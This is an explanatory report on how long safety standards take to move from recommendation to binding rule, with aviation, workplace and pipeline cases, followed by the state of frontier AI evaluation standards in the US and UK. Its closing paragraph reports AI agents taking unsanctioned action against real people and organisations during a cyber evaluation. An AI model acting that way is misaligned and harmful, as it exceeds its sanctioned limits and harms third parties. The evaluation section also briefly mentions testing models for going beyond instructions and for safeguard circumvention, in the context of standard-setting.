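# How long safety standards for evaluating frontier AI take to develop, and what delays them

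## The steps from an expert recommendation to a binding standard

A safety standard is a technical document that sets out what a product or system must achieve, how its maker must build it, or how to test it. Many standards begin as advice. An accident investigator or a scientific committee publishes a recommendation, which is a non-binding call for a safety measure, and years later a regulation may make the measure mandatory. Trains, aircraft, cars and factory machines all have safety rules that developed this way. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Experts want developers, the companies that build these models, to test them for dangerous abilities, and a standard for such tests would have to go through much the same steps from recommendation to regulation.

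A measure that experts already recommend takes years to become compulsory, partly because the people who recommend it seldom have the power to impose it. Several steps lie between the recommendation and the requirement, and different people are in charge of each. Any of them can wait, refuse or run out of money. The lag, meaning the time from a first recommendation to a later step, also depends heavily on which later step one picks.

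### From advice to duty

In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually takes the first step. It investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Its investigators need evidence of a hazard to make a recommendation, which the board addresses to whoever can best act on it, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a labour union. The board then tracks the recommendation until it can close the file, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. If the recipient does nothing, the process stops there.

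Research comes next, unless someone has already done it. Scientists and engineers in government laboratories, universities or industry find out whether the proposed measure works and how much of it is enough. They need money, data and a hazard specific enough to study, and they stall when the results conflict. Their work leads to a performance criterion and a test procedure, which any enforceable standard depends on. The criterion is a measurable result that a system must achieve, with a limit that separates pass from fail. The test procedure is a written method that anyone can use to check whether a system meets the criterion. Committees of engineers often write both, but they cannot start until research has found a quantity worth measuring, and even then they may fail to agree on the limit.

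Once they have a criterion, a regulator's staff or a standards committee can write a draft. A US agency publishes its draft as a proposed rule and invites comments from anyone, while a standards body puts its draft to its members for a vote. Objections or a finding that the costs outweigh the benefits can end a draft at this stage, and some drafts stall because other work takes priority. After the drafters respond to the comments, the draft is adopted when the agency issues the final text or the members approve it.

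A regulation is legally binding from its effective date, but a document from a private standards body becomes binding only if a legislature or regulator refers to it, which may never happen. The compliance date comes last. Meeting it is up to manufacturers and operators, who need certified products they can buy and install. They often ask for more time, or for an exemption for equipment already in use.

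The order of these steps can vary. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American sequence in an essay on standard-setting for AI safety. Informal networks of "industry safety experts" converge on good practice, private bodies turn some of it into standards, and the law later refers to those standards. In the European Union, the legislature often passes a generally worded law first and leaves the detail to standards bodies, so a legal duty can exist before anyone has written down how to meet it.

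### Kinds of standard

A voluntary standard is an agreed technical document that organisations can choose to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it still gives outsiders a minimum against which to judge a company and makes good practice cheaper to adopt. A binding standard is a technical requirement with legal force, either because it is part of a regulation or because a law refers to it and makes it compulsory.

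The European Commission asks European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards. An annex maps each requirement in the standard to a provision of the law, independent consultants check the mapping, and the national standards bodies vote. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that a standard's legal effect comes from its citation in the EU's Official Journal, not from its text. Authorities presume that a company following a cited standard has met the corresponding legal requirements, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company may choose another method, but it must then defend that method line by line. The EU has chosen to use harmonised standards for its AI Act.

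A second distinction, independent of the first, is between performance standards, which set the result, and design standards, which set the construction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, set both kinds in a 2008 rule, summarised in FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2023). Voice recorders had to keep two hours of sound, which is a performance standard, and be physically separate from the flight data recorder, which is a design standard. An inspector can check a design standard by looking at the equipment, but it ties makers to the construction the drafters had in mind. A performance standard leaves makers free to find a better construction, but it needs a test that everyone trusts.

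### The 25-hour cockpit voice recorder

A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' speech, radio traffic and other cockpit sounds, continually recording over the oldest audio. Recorders in 1966 kept the last 30 minutes. In December 1996, after the recording of a hard landing at Nashville had been erased this way, the NTSB recommended that recorders keep two hours. The FAA made this compulsory in March 2008, more than eleven years later.

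Two-hour recordings also proved too short. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway on which four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before it climbed away. By the time the airline grasped how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the sound. The NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) lists this case among many others. In it, the board asked the FAA to require 25-hour recorders in all new aeroplanes that must carry a voice recorder (Recommendation A-18-030), and to have existing aeroplanes retrofitted with them by January 2024 (A-18-031). The board conceded that some reports arrive too late for even a 25-hour recorder to preserve the sound, and investigators did not learn of the San Francisco event until 46 hours after it happened.

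The research, the criterion and a foreign binding standard all existed before the American recommendation, so there was little left to work out about what the recorder should do or how to build it. Since September 2013, ED-112A, the technical specification that all manufacturers use, had included provisions for a 25-hour recorder. New recorder models had to meet that specification from December 2013, according to FAA's *AC 20-186* (2016), although manufacturers did not have to choose the 25-hour version. Europe's aviation safety agency proposed 15 hours in 2013, but after comments and a technical review the EU settled on 25 in 2015, for aircraft above 27,000 kg built from 2021. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, adopted the same figure in 2016, reasoning that a recorder must cover the longest flights, the delays around them and the time people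 need to secure the device.

The rest still took more than seven years. The table counts from 10 October 2018, when the NTSB issued the recommendation. "Airliners" here means aircraft that scheduled airlines operate under Part 121 of the US rules, and transport aircraft designed for air carriers and certified for 30 or more passenger seats.

| Step | Date | Time since the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
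| FAA commits itself to making a rule | 15 March 2023 | 4 years 5 months |
| FAA publishes the proposed rule | 4 December 2023 | 5 years 2 months |
| An Act of Congress imposes the duty on airliners | 16 May 2024 | 5 years 7 months |
| Duty begins for new airliners | 16 May 2025 | 6 years 7 months |
| FAA publishes the final rule | 2 February 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| Duty begins for other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more | 2 February 2027 | 8 years 4 months |
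| Duty begins for lighter new aircraft | 2 February 2029 | 10 years 4 months |
| Deadline for existing airliners, under the Act | 16 May 2030 | 11 years 7 months |

About three-fifths of the time to the final rule passed before the FAA committed to making one. A later NTSB report on a runway near-collision in New York sets out the board's correspondence with the FAA, and the first FAA reply it lists is dated 23 May 2023. Two months earlier, after a run of near misses, the FAA had held a summit of some 200 aviation safety leaders, which led to its promise of a rule. Meanwhile, by the NTSB's count, lost recordings hampered at least 18 more investigations after October 2018. One was into the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in the air in January 2024. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters, "There is nothing on the cockpit voice recorder."

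The cost of equipping new aircraft does not explain the wait well. In its final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the FAA estimated the extra cost of a 25-hour unit at between almost nothing and $5,209, and the total cost at no more than $69.7 million over 20 years. The agency could not estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, but it calculated that saving five lives at any time in those 20 years would cover the cost.

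The FAA received 114 submissions during the comment stage and changed the rule in response. Pilots' unions feared that employers or prosecutors would misuse a full day of recorded cockpit conversation, and the FAA answered that its existing limits on using recordings would apply regardless of length. Makers of smaller aircraft pointed out that the European and international requirements did not cover aircraft below 27,000 kg, so they still had certification work to do. The FAA gave them three years instead of the one it had proposed. Congress had already put the requirement for new airliners into force by statute, almost nine months before the final rule appeared.

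The rule does not cover any aircraft built before its dates. The FAA gave two reasons. Congress had told it that nothing in the Act should widen or delay the pending proposal, and retrofitting an estimated 23,273 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million in equipment, against $151 million for the new ones, both before discounting. The NTSB disputed the basis of this comparison in its comment on the proposal (NTSB, 2024). It put the number of aeroplanes covered by its retrofit request at about 13,500, argued that operators could swap the units during regular maintenance, and observed that an aeroplane can fly for more than 40 years. The two counts differ partly because the FAA included smaller aircraft and freighters that the NTSB's search had missed.

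The Act extends the requirement to part of the existing fleet. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice to operators, confirms that existing airliners must have the longer recorder by May 2030 and that no further rule is needed. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* says the existing fleet will keep two-hour recorders unless owners upgrade, but this is true only of aircraft outside the Act. These are mostly business jets, charter aircraft and other smaller types, and they have no deadline, though the NTSB is still asking for one.

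### What a standard for evaluating a frontier model could fix

Checking how long a recorder keeps sound is simple in principle. Testers run it for more than 25 hours and listen to what remains. An evaluation of a frontier model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. To test an ability, evaluators might give the model a set of practice computer networks to break into and count the successes. To test behaviour, they might set a task that the model could finish faster by going beyond its instructions, and record how often it does so. To test safeguards, they try to extract harmful help despite the developer's built-in refusals and filters. Some studies also measure people, comparing a group that performs a task with the model to a group that performs it without. The difference between their results is called uplift.

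Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities through better prompts, added tools or further training. A model that fails a task without tools may complete it once it can run code or search for information. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it.

A standard for frontier AI would mostly have to be a performance standard, because a design standard requires knowing which construction is safe. Bisconti and Galisai point out that for many AI systems, nobody can explain the inner workings in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests.

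Such a standard could begin by specifying which ability or tendency to measure and which tasks represent it. This choice matters because benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions, often reward matching surface patterns over skill that carries over to new problems.

The standard could also specify which model version and tools to use, how much elicitation to do and how many times to repeat the test. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so two honest laboratories will not get identical outputs. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore have the standard define a result as reproducible if the measured property stays stable when conditions are varied in a controlled way. A laboratory would first take a baseline with the software versions and the source of randomness held constant, then change the conditions in set ways and measure how much the result changes.

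Third, the two authors suggest reporting confidence intervals, the variance across runs and hardware, and what the evaluation covered and left out. A score alone doesn't show how much results vary between runs or which abilities nobody tested.

The fourth is which result requires action, meaning the limit at which a developer must add safeguards, delay a release or order a new assessment. Without such a limit, a developer can follow the rest of the standard, report an alarming result and have no obligation to do anything more. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general AI standard can set these limits, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the limits to standards for particular sectors and, where no limit is known, require a gradual release under monitoring. They are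 writing about AI systems in general, and their proposal suits frontier models poorly, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector whose authorities could set the limit.

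## How long past safety standards took

The 25-hour recorder rule took seven years and four months from recommendation to final text. That is close to the average in the best systematic count of American safety rules, although the count covers workplaces, not aircraft, and starts timing later in the process. The count was made in 2012 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO worked out how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets binding safety standards for most American employers, had spent on each major standard over thirty years.

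### Fifty-eight workplace standards

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 new standards and substantive updates that OSHA classed as significant and finished between 1981 and 2010. Of these, 35 dealt with safety hazards such as scaffolds and trenches, and 23 with health hazards such as benzene and asbestos. They took seven years and nine months on average, with the quickest taking 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

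GAO also lists how long each standard took. The median, calculated from that list, is 7.8 years, and the middle half of the standards took roughly 4 to 11 years. Ten took less than three years, and sixteen took ten years or more.

GAO counted from when OSHA first announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it was working on a standard, usually by asking for information or giving advance notice of a proposal. If OSHA had done neither, GAO counted from the standard's first appearance on the agency's twice-yearly agenda. It stopped counting when OSHA published the final rule. The figures therefore leave out any years in which scientists or unions pressed OSHA to act before the count began, and the time employers had to comply after the rule was published.

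On average, 54 of the 93 months OSHA took to issue a standard came before it published a proposal, and 39 came after. Similarly, five of the seven years spent on the 25-hour recorder passed before the FAA published a proposal.

GAO found no steady trend in how long standards took. Those finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average, those finished in the 1990s took 118, and those finished in the 2000s took 91. Health standards took six years and four months, compared with eight and a half years for safety standards, although several experts told GAO that health standards are harder to issue. Deadlines may partly explain why health standards were faster. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, six of them health standards, and those nine took 55 months on average.

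OSHA's fastest standard, which took 15 months, was an attempt to set or update exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992. The average excludes standards OSHA had not finished. For example, its staff had been working on a silica standard since 1997 and had already spent about twice the average time on it when GAO reported.

But OSHA is a slow agency. It takes 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, and several times as long as some other regulators, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a report on a Senate hearing about the study. That would put the EPA at a little over five years. GAO could not always explain why OSHA took so long. Revae Moran, a GAO director, told senators that a 19-year wait for a scaffold standard "doesn't necessarily make sense", according to Safety+Health's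 *A delayed process*.

### Voluntary standards

Private standards bodies work to much shorter schedules, at least officially. Committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. Course notes from Standard Norge (2020), the Norwegian member, give up to 36 months as the default. An older ISO planner had tracks of 24, 36 and 48 months, so the official schedules have become shorter.

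These are planned durations, and actual ones are harder to find. In November 2023 an ISO committee registered a revision of ISO 7372, a directory of data elements for trade, with 24 months to complete it. By February the project leader thought this was too short, and the committee extended the period to 36 months, according to ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024). One project cannot establish an average. Even a full list of published standards might make ISO look faster than it is, because the list would omit cancelled projects, and a committee that misses its limit dates must act or eventually lose the project.

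The tracks also leave out early work. ISO's planner counts time only from when members approve a new project, but committees often spend time on an idea before asking for approval. According to ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a personal blog post by a long-serving committee member, revised rules require a committee to finish this preliminary work within 24 months or have it cancelled. A project could therefore use all 24 months, take the longest track, and produce a voluntary standard about five years after the committee first took it up, without missing a deadline.

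### What becomes of a recommendation

GAO starts counting only after a regulator has decided to act. We have to follow the recommendations to see what happens before that decision and how often nothing happens.

In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues at InvestigateTV and Indiana University's Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism counted 1,752 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had issued since 2000, 1,396 of them to the FAA. The NTSB either closed nearly a quarter of those sent to the FAA as "unacceptable action" or replaced them with new ones after another crash. Another 187 were still open, and the NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of these. Fifteen had been open for more than a decade.

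The reporters' figure of a quarter combines recommendations closed as unacceptable with those the board replaced, so it isn't the share that the FAA refused. The board may replace a recommendation with a better one after learning from a later accident. It can also close a recommendation as unacceptable when the FAA has done part of what it asked. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people, the board asked the FAA to require equipment that warns pilots of such mistakes on all types of commercial aircraft. The FAA required it for airlines but not for other for-hire flights, and the board closed the recommendation as unacceptable.

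The board's own figures are more favorable. NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2007) claims an 82 percent acceptance rate for more than 12,600 recommendations over forty years. In 2025, across all kinds of transport, NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable. These figures don't measure how long the responses took, and many of the recommendations were for something much easier than a regulation, such as a clearer manual. The board itself also decides what counts as acceptable, and it can be too generous, as it was with pipelines.

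### Shut-off valves on pipelines

When a pipeline bursts, its operator must close the valves on either side of the break. Someone has to travel to a manual valve, but staff can close a remote-controlled valve from a control room, and an automatic valve closes by itself when the pressure drops. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) approved its *Special study of effects of delay in shutting down failed pipeline systems* on 30 December 1970 and asked the Department of Transportation to develop standards for rapid shutdown.

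The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) traces the federal response to slow pipeline shutdowns. In 1986, a gasoline line ruptured in Mounds View, Minnesota, and two people died. Technicians needed an hour and 40 minutes to close a manual valve, and the National Transportation Safety Board asked for remote-controlled valves on such lines. In 1994, a gas line exploded in Edison, New Jersey, and the operator took two and a half hours to shut it while eight apartment buildings burned. The board then asked for automatic or remote-controlled valves on gas lines in cities and environmentally sensitive areas. The Department of Transportation's rules of 2000 and 2003 told operators to consider such valves, but let each operator decide based on its own risk analysis and set no maximum shutdown time. The board expected the 2003 rule to get more valves installed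 and closed its Edison recommendation as acceptably addressed. In September 2010, a gas line exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and the operator took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

Congress ordered a rule in the Pipeline Safety Act of 2011. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) proposed one in February 2020, missed a new deadline that December, and issued the final rule on 8 April 2022. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022) requires operators of most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches across to be able to isolate a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it. The National Academies note that this limit removes the discretion operators had under the earlier rules. PHMSA estimated that the rule would cost about $5.9 million a year. The agency had to amend it in 2024 after a federal appeals court ruling (PHMSA, 2024).

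How long the rule took depends on the starting point, so critics and defenders of the regulator can accurately cite different figures. The final rule came 51 years and three months after the 1970 study, and two years and two months after the published proposal. It came a little over ten years after the 2011 Act, and PHMSA calls it the result of a "decade-long" effort.

The 51-year figure needs the most care because it counts from NTSB's original request, which NTSB worded as a request for a study to develop shutdown standards, not for an immediate requirement to install valves. JPT's *US Will Require Valves on New Pipelines To Prevent Disasters* dates the board's call for automatic or remote-controlled valves to the 1990s, which would make the lag less than 33 years. GAO's method would give a little over ten years, since PHMSA had published advance notices before Congress passed the Act.

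How long the standard took depends just as much on the end point chosen. The rule took effect six months after publication, but only for new and replaced lines. Hundreds of thousands of miles of older pipe have no deadline. PHMSA says the law forbids it from applying a new installation standard to existing pipelines. The NTSB disagrees and has asked Congress to make that authority explicit.

### Eight cases compared

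The table shows the longer kind of lag, counted from the NTSB recommendation usually cited for each measure to the final rule, and then to the date by which everyone covered had to comply. Train control means equipment that stops a train automatically before a collision, and the fuel-tank measure reduces flammable vapour in airliners' tanks. The last three rows come from the list of open recommendations kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards. Their lags are counted to June 2026.

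| Measure | Recommendation | Final rule | Full compliance | Lag to rule | Lag to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | 1970 | January 2010 | December 2020 | about 40 years | about 50 years |
| Rapid pipeline shut-off | December 1970 | April 2022 | no date for existing lines | 51 years 3 months | no end date |
| Less flammable fuel tanks | December 1996 | July 2008 | December 2017 | 11 years 7 months | 21 years |
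| Two-hour voice recorders | December 1996 | March 2008 | April 2012 | 11 years 3 months | 15 years 4 months |
| 25-hour voice recorders | October 2018 | February 2026 | May 2030, existing airliners only | 7 years 4 months | 11 years 7 months |
| Event data recorders in heavy trucks | October 2010 | none | none | 15 years 8 months so far | no end date |
| Speed limiters in heavy vehicles | July 2012 | none | none | 13 years 11 months so far | no end date |
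| Alcohol detection in new cars | September 2022 | none | none | 3 years 9 months so far | no end date |

The five finished rules have a median lag of 11 years and 7 months, almost four years more than the OSHA median. The difference is partly due to the earlier starting point and partly because slow cases get more attention. People write about train control because it took half a century, but rarely about a maintenance manual that a manufacturer corrected on request.

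One such correction followed a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, that killed all ten people aboard in September 2022. A missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control system come apart. The NTSB sent recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, which rewrote its manual so that mechanics fit a new ring after every repair. The company also warned operators about unapproved seals that made correct assembly harder. The NTSB closed all three related recommendations in April 2026, about three and a half years after the crash. None of these changes needed a regulation, so they would not appear in a table of regulations.

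Leaving out unfinished rules has the opposite effect. It makes the process look faster than it is, because a rule that was never issued has no lag to average. Even if regulators had issued the three missing rules in June 2026, the median for all eight would have risen to nearly 13 years. Many other cases are also unfinished. NHTSA's list has about 120 open recommendations, of which about 50 are more than ten years old, and the oldest dates from February 1999.

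Some of that waiting is justified, because regulators are sometimes right to refuse a recommendation. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that his agency had to show that a rule's benefits justified its cost, while the NTSB can make recommendations without doing so. There can also be safety arguments on both sides. In a 2013 study that PHMSA summarises, GAO warned that automated valves can close by accident and thought that operators should decide about them case by case, even though San Bruno had shown more than two years earlier the harm a slow shutdown could do. Other recommendations are conditional. In 2011 the NTSB asked NHTSA to set standards against liquid sloshing in tanker trucks "if warranted" by research. Dropping the idea would be correct if the research showed that no standard was needed, yet the item has been on the list for some 15 years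 like any other.

### What carries over to a new technology

For a binding standard, a reasonable starting estimate is 5 to 15 years from the first specific recommendation to the final rule, if a rule is issued at all. This is a judgement based on OSHA's standards, the middle half of which took 4 to 11 years, with some time added for the period before a regulator starts work. That period was four years and five months for the 25-hour recorder. In the cases with a known date for full compliance, it took another 4 to 11 years after the final rule. A voluntary standard could plausibly appear two to five years after a committee starts work on it.

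The chance that no rule is ever issued is harder to estimate. The NTSB figures imply that between a tenth and a quarter of recommendations fail, depending on who is counting and how they define failure. Recommendations that require a new regulation probably fail more often, because the total includes many easy requests.

The 5-to-15-year range should be adjusted to the specifics of each case. It comes from American agencies that already had legal authority over the industry and were dealing with physical hazards, often after people had died. A new technology may have no regulator with the power to act, and no record of accidents that might persuade a legislature to create one. Either would raise the estimate. A firm deadline from Congress or a court should lower it, judging by the nine OSHA standards with such deadlines, which took 55 months on average, though PHMSA missed its deadline for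 the valve rule by more than a year. Without adjustment, the range implies a final rule between 2028 and 2038 for a recommendation published in 2023.

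## How far standards for evaluating frontier models have come

The estimate of 2028 to 2038 for a final rule assumes that experts made their first recommendation in 2023. Several groups did call for testing standards that year. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, argued that governments needed a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and the means to enforce compliance. It suggested that early standards should have developers assess a model's dangerous abilities before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

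The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the paper described practices those policies could include, such as model evaluation.

Both papers called for evaluation but gave no test procedure or limit that should stop a release, much like the NTSB's 1970 request for pipeline shutdown standards. Counting from July 2023 therefore makes progress look about a year slower than counting from the first detailed American draft, which appeared in July 2024.

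### American guidance on how to test

That draft came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance but cannot make anyone follow it. The NIST centre that tests frontier models, now called CAISSI, was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. It has started one guidance document on evaluation under each name.

AI 800-1 covers how to manage the risk that someone will misuse a model. Under its drafts of July 2024 and January 2025, developers should identify which kinds of misuse to worry about, protect the model from theft, measure how much it would help an attacker, and delay release until they have dealt with the risk. Both drafts leave developers to decide how much risk is too much. The second draft added an appendix on evaluation and material on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. It also emphasised marginal risk,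 meaning the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools already offer.

AI 800-2 is narrower and closer to a test procedure. It covers automated benchmarks, which a computer can run and score without human judges. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and the agency asked commenters which of the listed practices were already established.

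Under the draft described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators would first write down which ability they want to measure and how the result will be used. They would then choose a benchmark and record whether it measures that ability directly or by proxy. They would also have to set the test conditions, since these can affect the score. For example, a model with internet access may look up the answers, and one that spends more effort on reasoning may score higher at greater cost. Evaluators should report the score with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

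This guidance is useful for running and reporting a test, but it leaves the choice of tasks to the evaluator and sets no limit. Two laboratories could follow every recommendation, pick different cyber benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Their reports would at least state what each had measured, so a reader could see why they disagreed.

The draft also says that automated benchmarks suit structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and work less well when people take part in the test. That excludes some of the most important questions about frontier models, such as whether a model would help a novice produce a pathogen. NIST said in January that it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*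 (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses. An uplift study needs volunteers, a comparison group and a task that is safe to practise, so its designers face choices that never come up with an automated benchmark.

NIST is taking comments on its draft of SP 2400-801 until 22 February 2027. The last confirmed versions of AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 are also drafts, although NIST did publish a companion document on benchmark statistics, AI 800-3, in February 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Final versions would still be voluntary, so a developer could ignore them without breaking any federal law.

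### A classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, attaches a threshold to a test, but both are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an essay by Mingyan Liu, describes the process. A small group of national security officials builds a benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners". These organisations receive the most advanced models early, and they include companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

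Liu's main objection is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside experts are in a position to catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can check whether the government has chosen them properly.

American regulators often combine these roles, writing a standard and then enforcing it, as the FAA does with voice recorders. But the FAA had to publish its proposed limit and answer comments on it, a public check that the NSA director does not face.

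There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Published tasks could end up in the next model's training data, and a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Liu's remedy would preserve most of the secrecy while having federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't rely on funding from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable.

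Independent assessors could make the threshold more trustworthy, but it would still be of little use to anyone without a security clearance. A state legislature cannot copy a secret limit into a law, and a smaller developer cannot test its own model against it. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. Crossing the threshold leads to a request for early access, and a developer that grants the request does not commit to adding any particular safeguard.

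In September 2026, the White House announced a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company committed to having internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, a team with the authority to run those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Cato welcomes that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence. It also thinks the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public promise.

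That may give the accord some force, but the auditor's job is to check whether the company has adopted the controls and the team. Judging whether the tests behind those controls are any good is harder, and auditors have no agreed standard for doing so.

### State laws

California has gone further than the federal government by making some duties compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

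These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model's abilities dangerous. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

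California's SB 53 does not specify any tests or passing scores. Each developer sets its own thresholds and is legally required to follow them, so a cautious company takes on stricter obligations than a careless one. The American pipeline rules of 2000 and 2003 had a similar weakness, because they left the choice of valves to each operator. SB 53 does require developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare companies' thresholds and criticize the weakest.

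The law also requires a developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. This could give a voluntary NIST document some influence without new legislation, because a company that ignored a widely accepted test procedure would have to publicly explain why. How much influence depends on which explanations state officials accept. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

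New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds.

Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but needs an outside standard to judge whether those were the right tests. Illinois has about a year to find such a standard. Without one, its first auditors will mostly be checking companies against the companies' own documents.

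California's SB 813 offers another way to get that outside judgement. As introduced in February 2025, it would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits. Each organisation would propose its own way of assessing risk. Legislators wouldn't have to agree on a test first, but developers could look for a lenient certifier, so the state would still need some basis for refusing lenient certifiers.

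### Congress after the November elections

A federal law could replace this patchwork with one test for the whole country. The November 2026 elections improved the chances of such a law, but not enough to make one likely soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them, since several Republican senators also want action.

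The president's veto is a bigger obstacle, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. Even if all the Democrats voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that a bill able to win that many votes today might be too weak to do much good.

He thinks some measures could pass sooner, including whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress and better security against model theft. These could all become law without agreement on how to test a model, which is probably part of their appeal.

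The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department would have to devise the tests. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

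Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says AI has "no common measuring stick" for deciding when a model becomes dangerous. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and match each level with safeguards. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

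The proposal addresses the right gap, but six months is very short. Even OSHA's fastest major standard took 15 months. The proposal is modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, whose hazards were better understood. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a facility holds, which an inspector can measure. Nobody has yet found a comparable quantity for an AI model. The agencies could probably publish a list of levels in six months, but they would have to rely on expert judgement to assign models to them.

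### British and international work

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is mainly responsible for developing methods to evaluate them. On 12 October 2026 it published a plan to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A standard that covered only tests before release would address these risks too late.

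Testing can create a risk. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. A test procedure for such agents will therefore have to cover how to contain them as well as score them.

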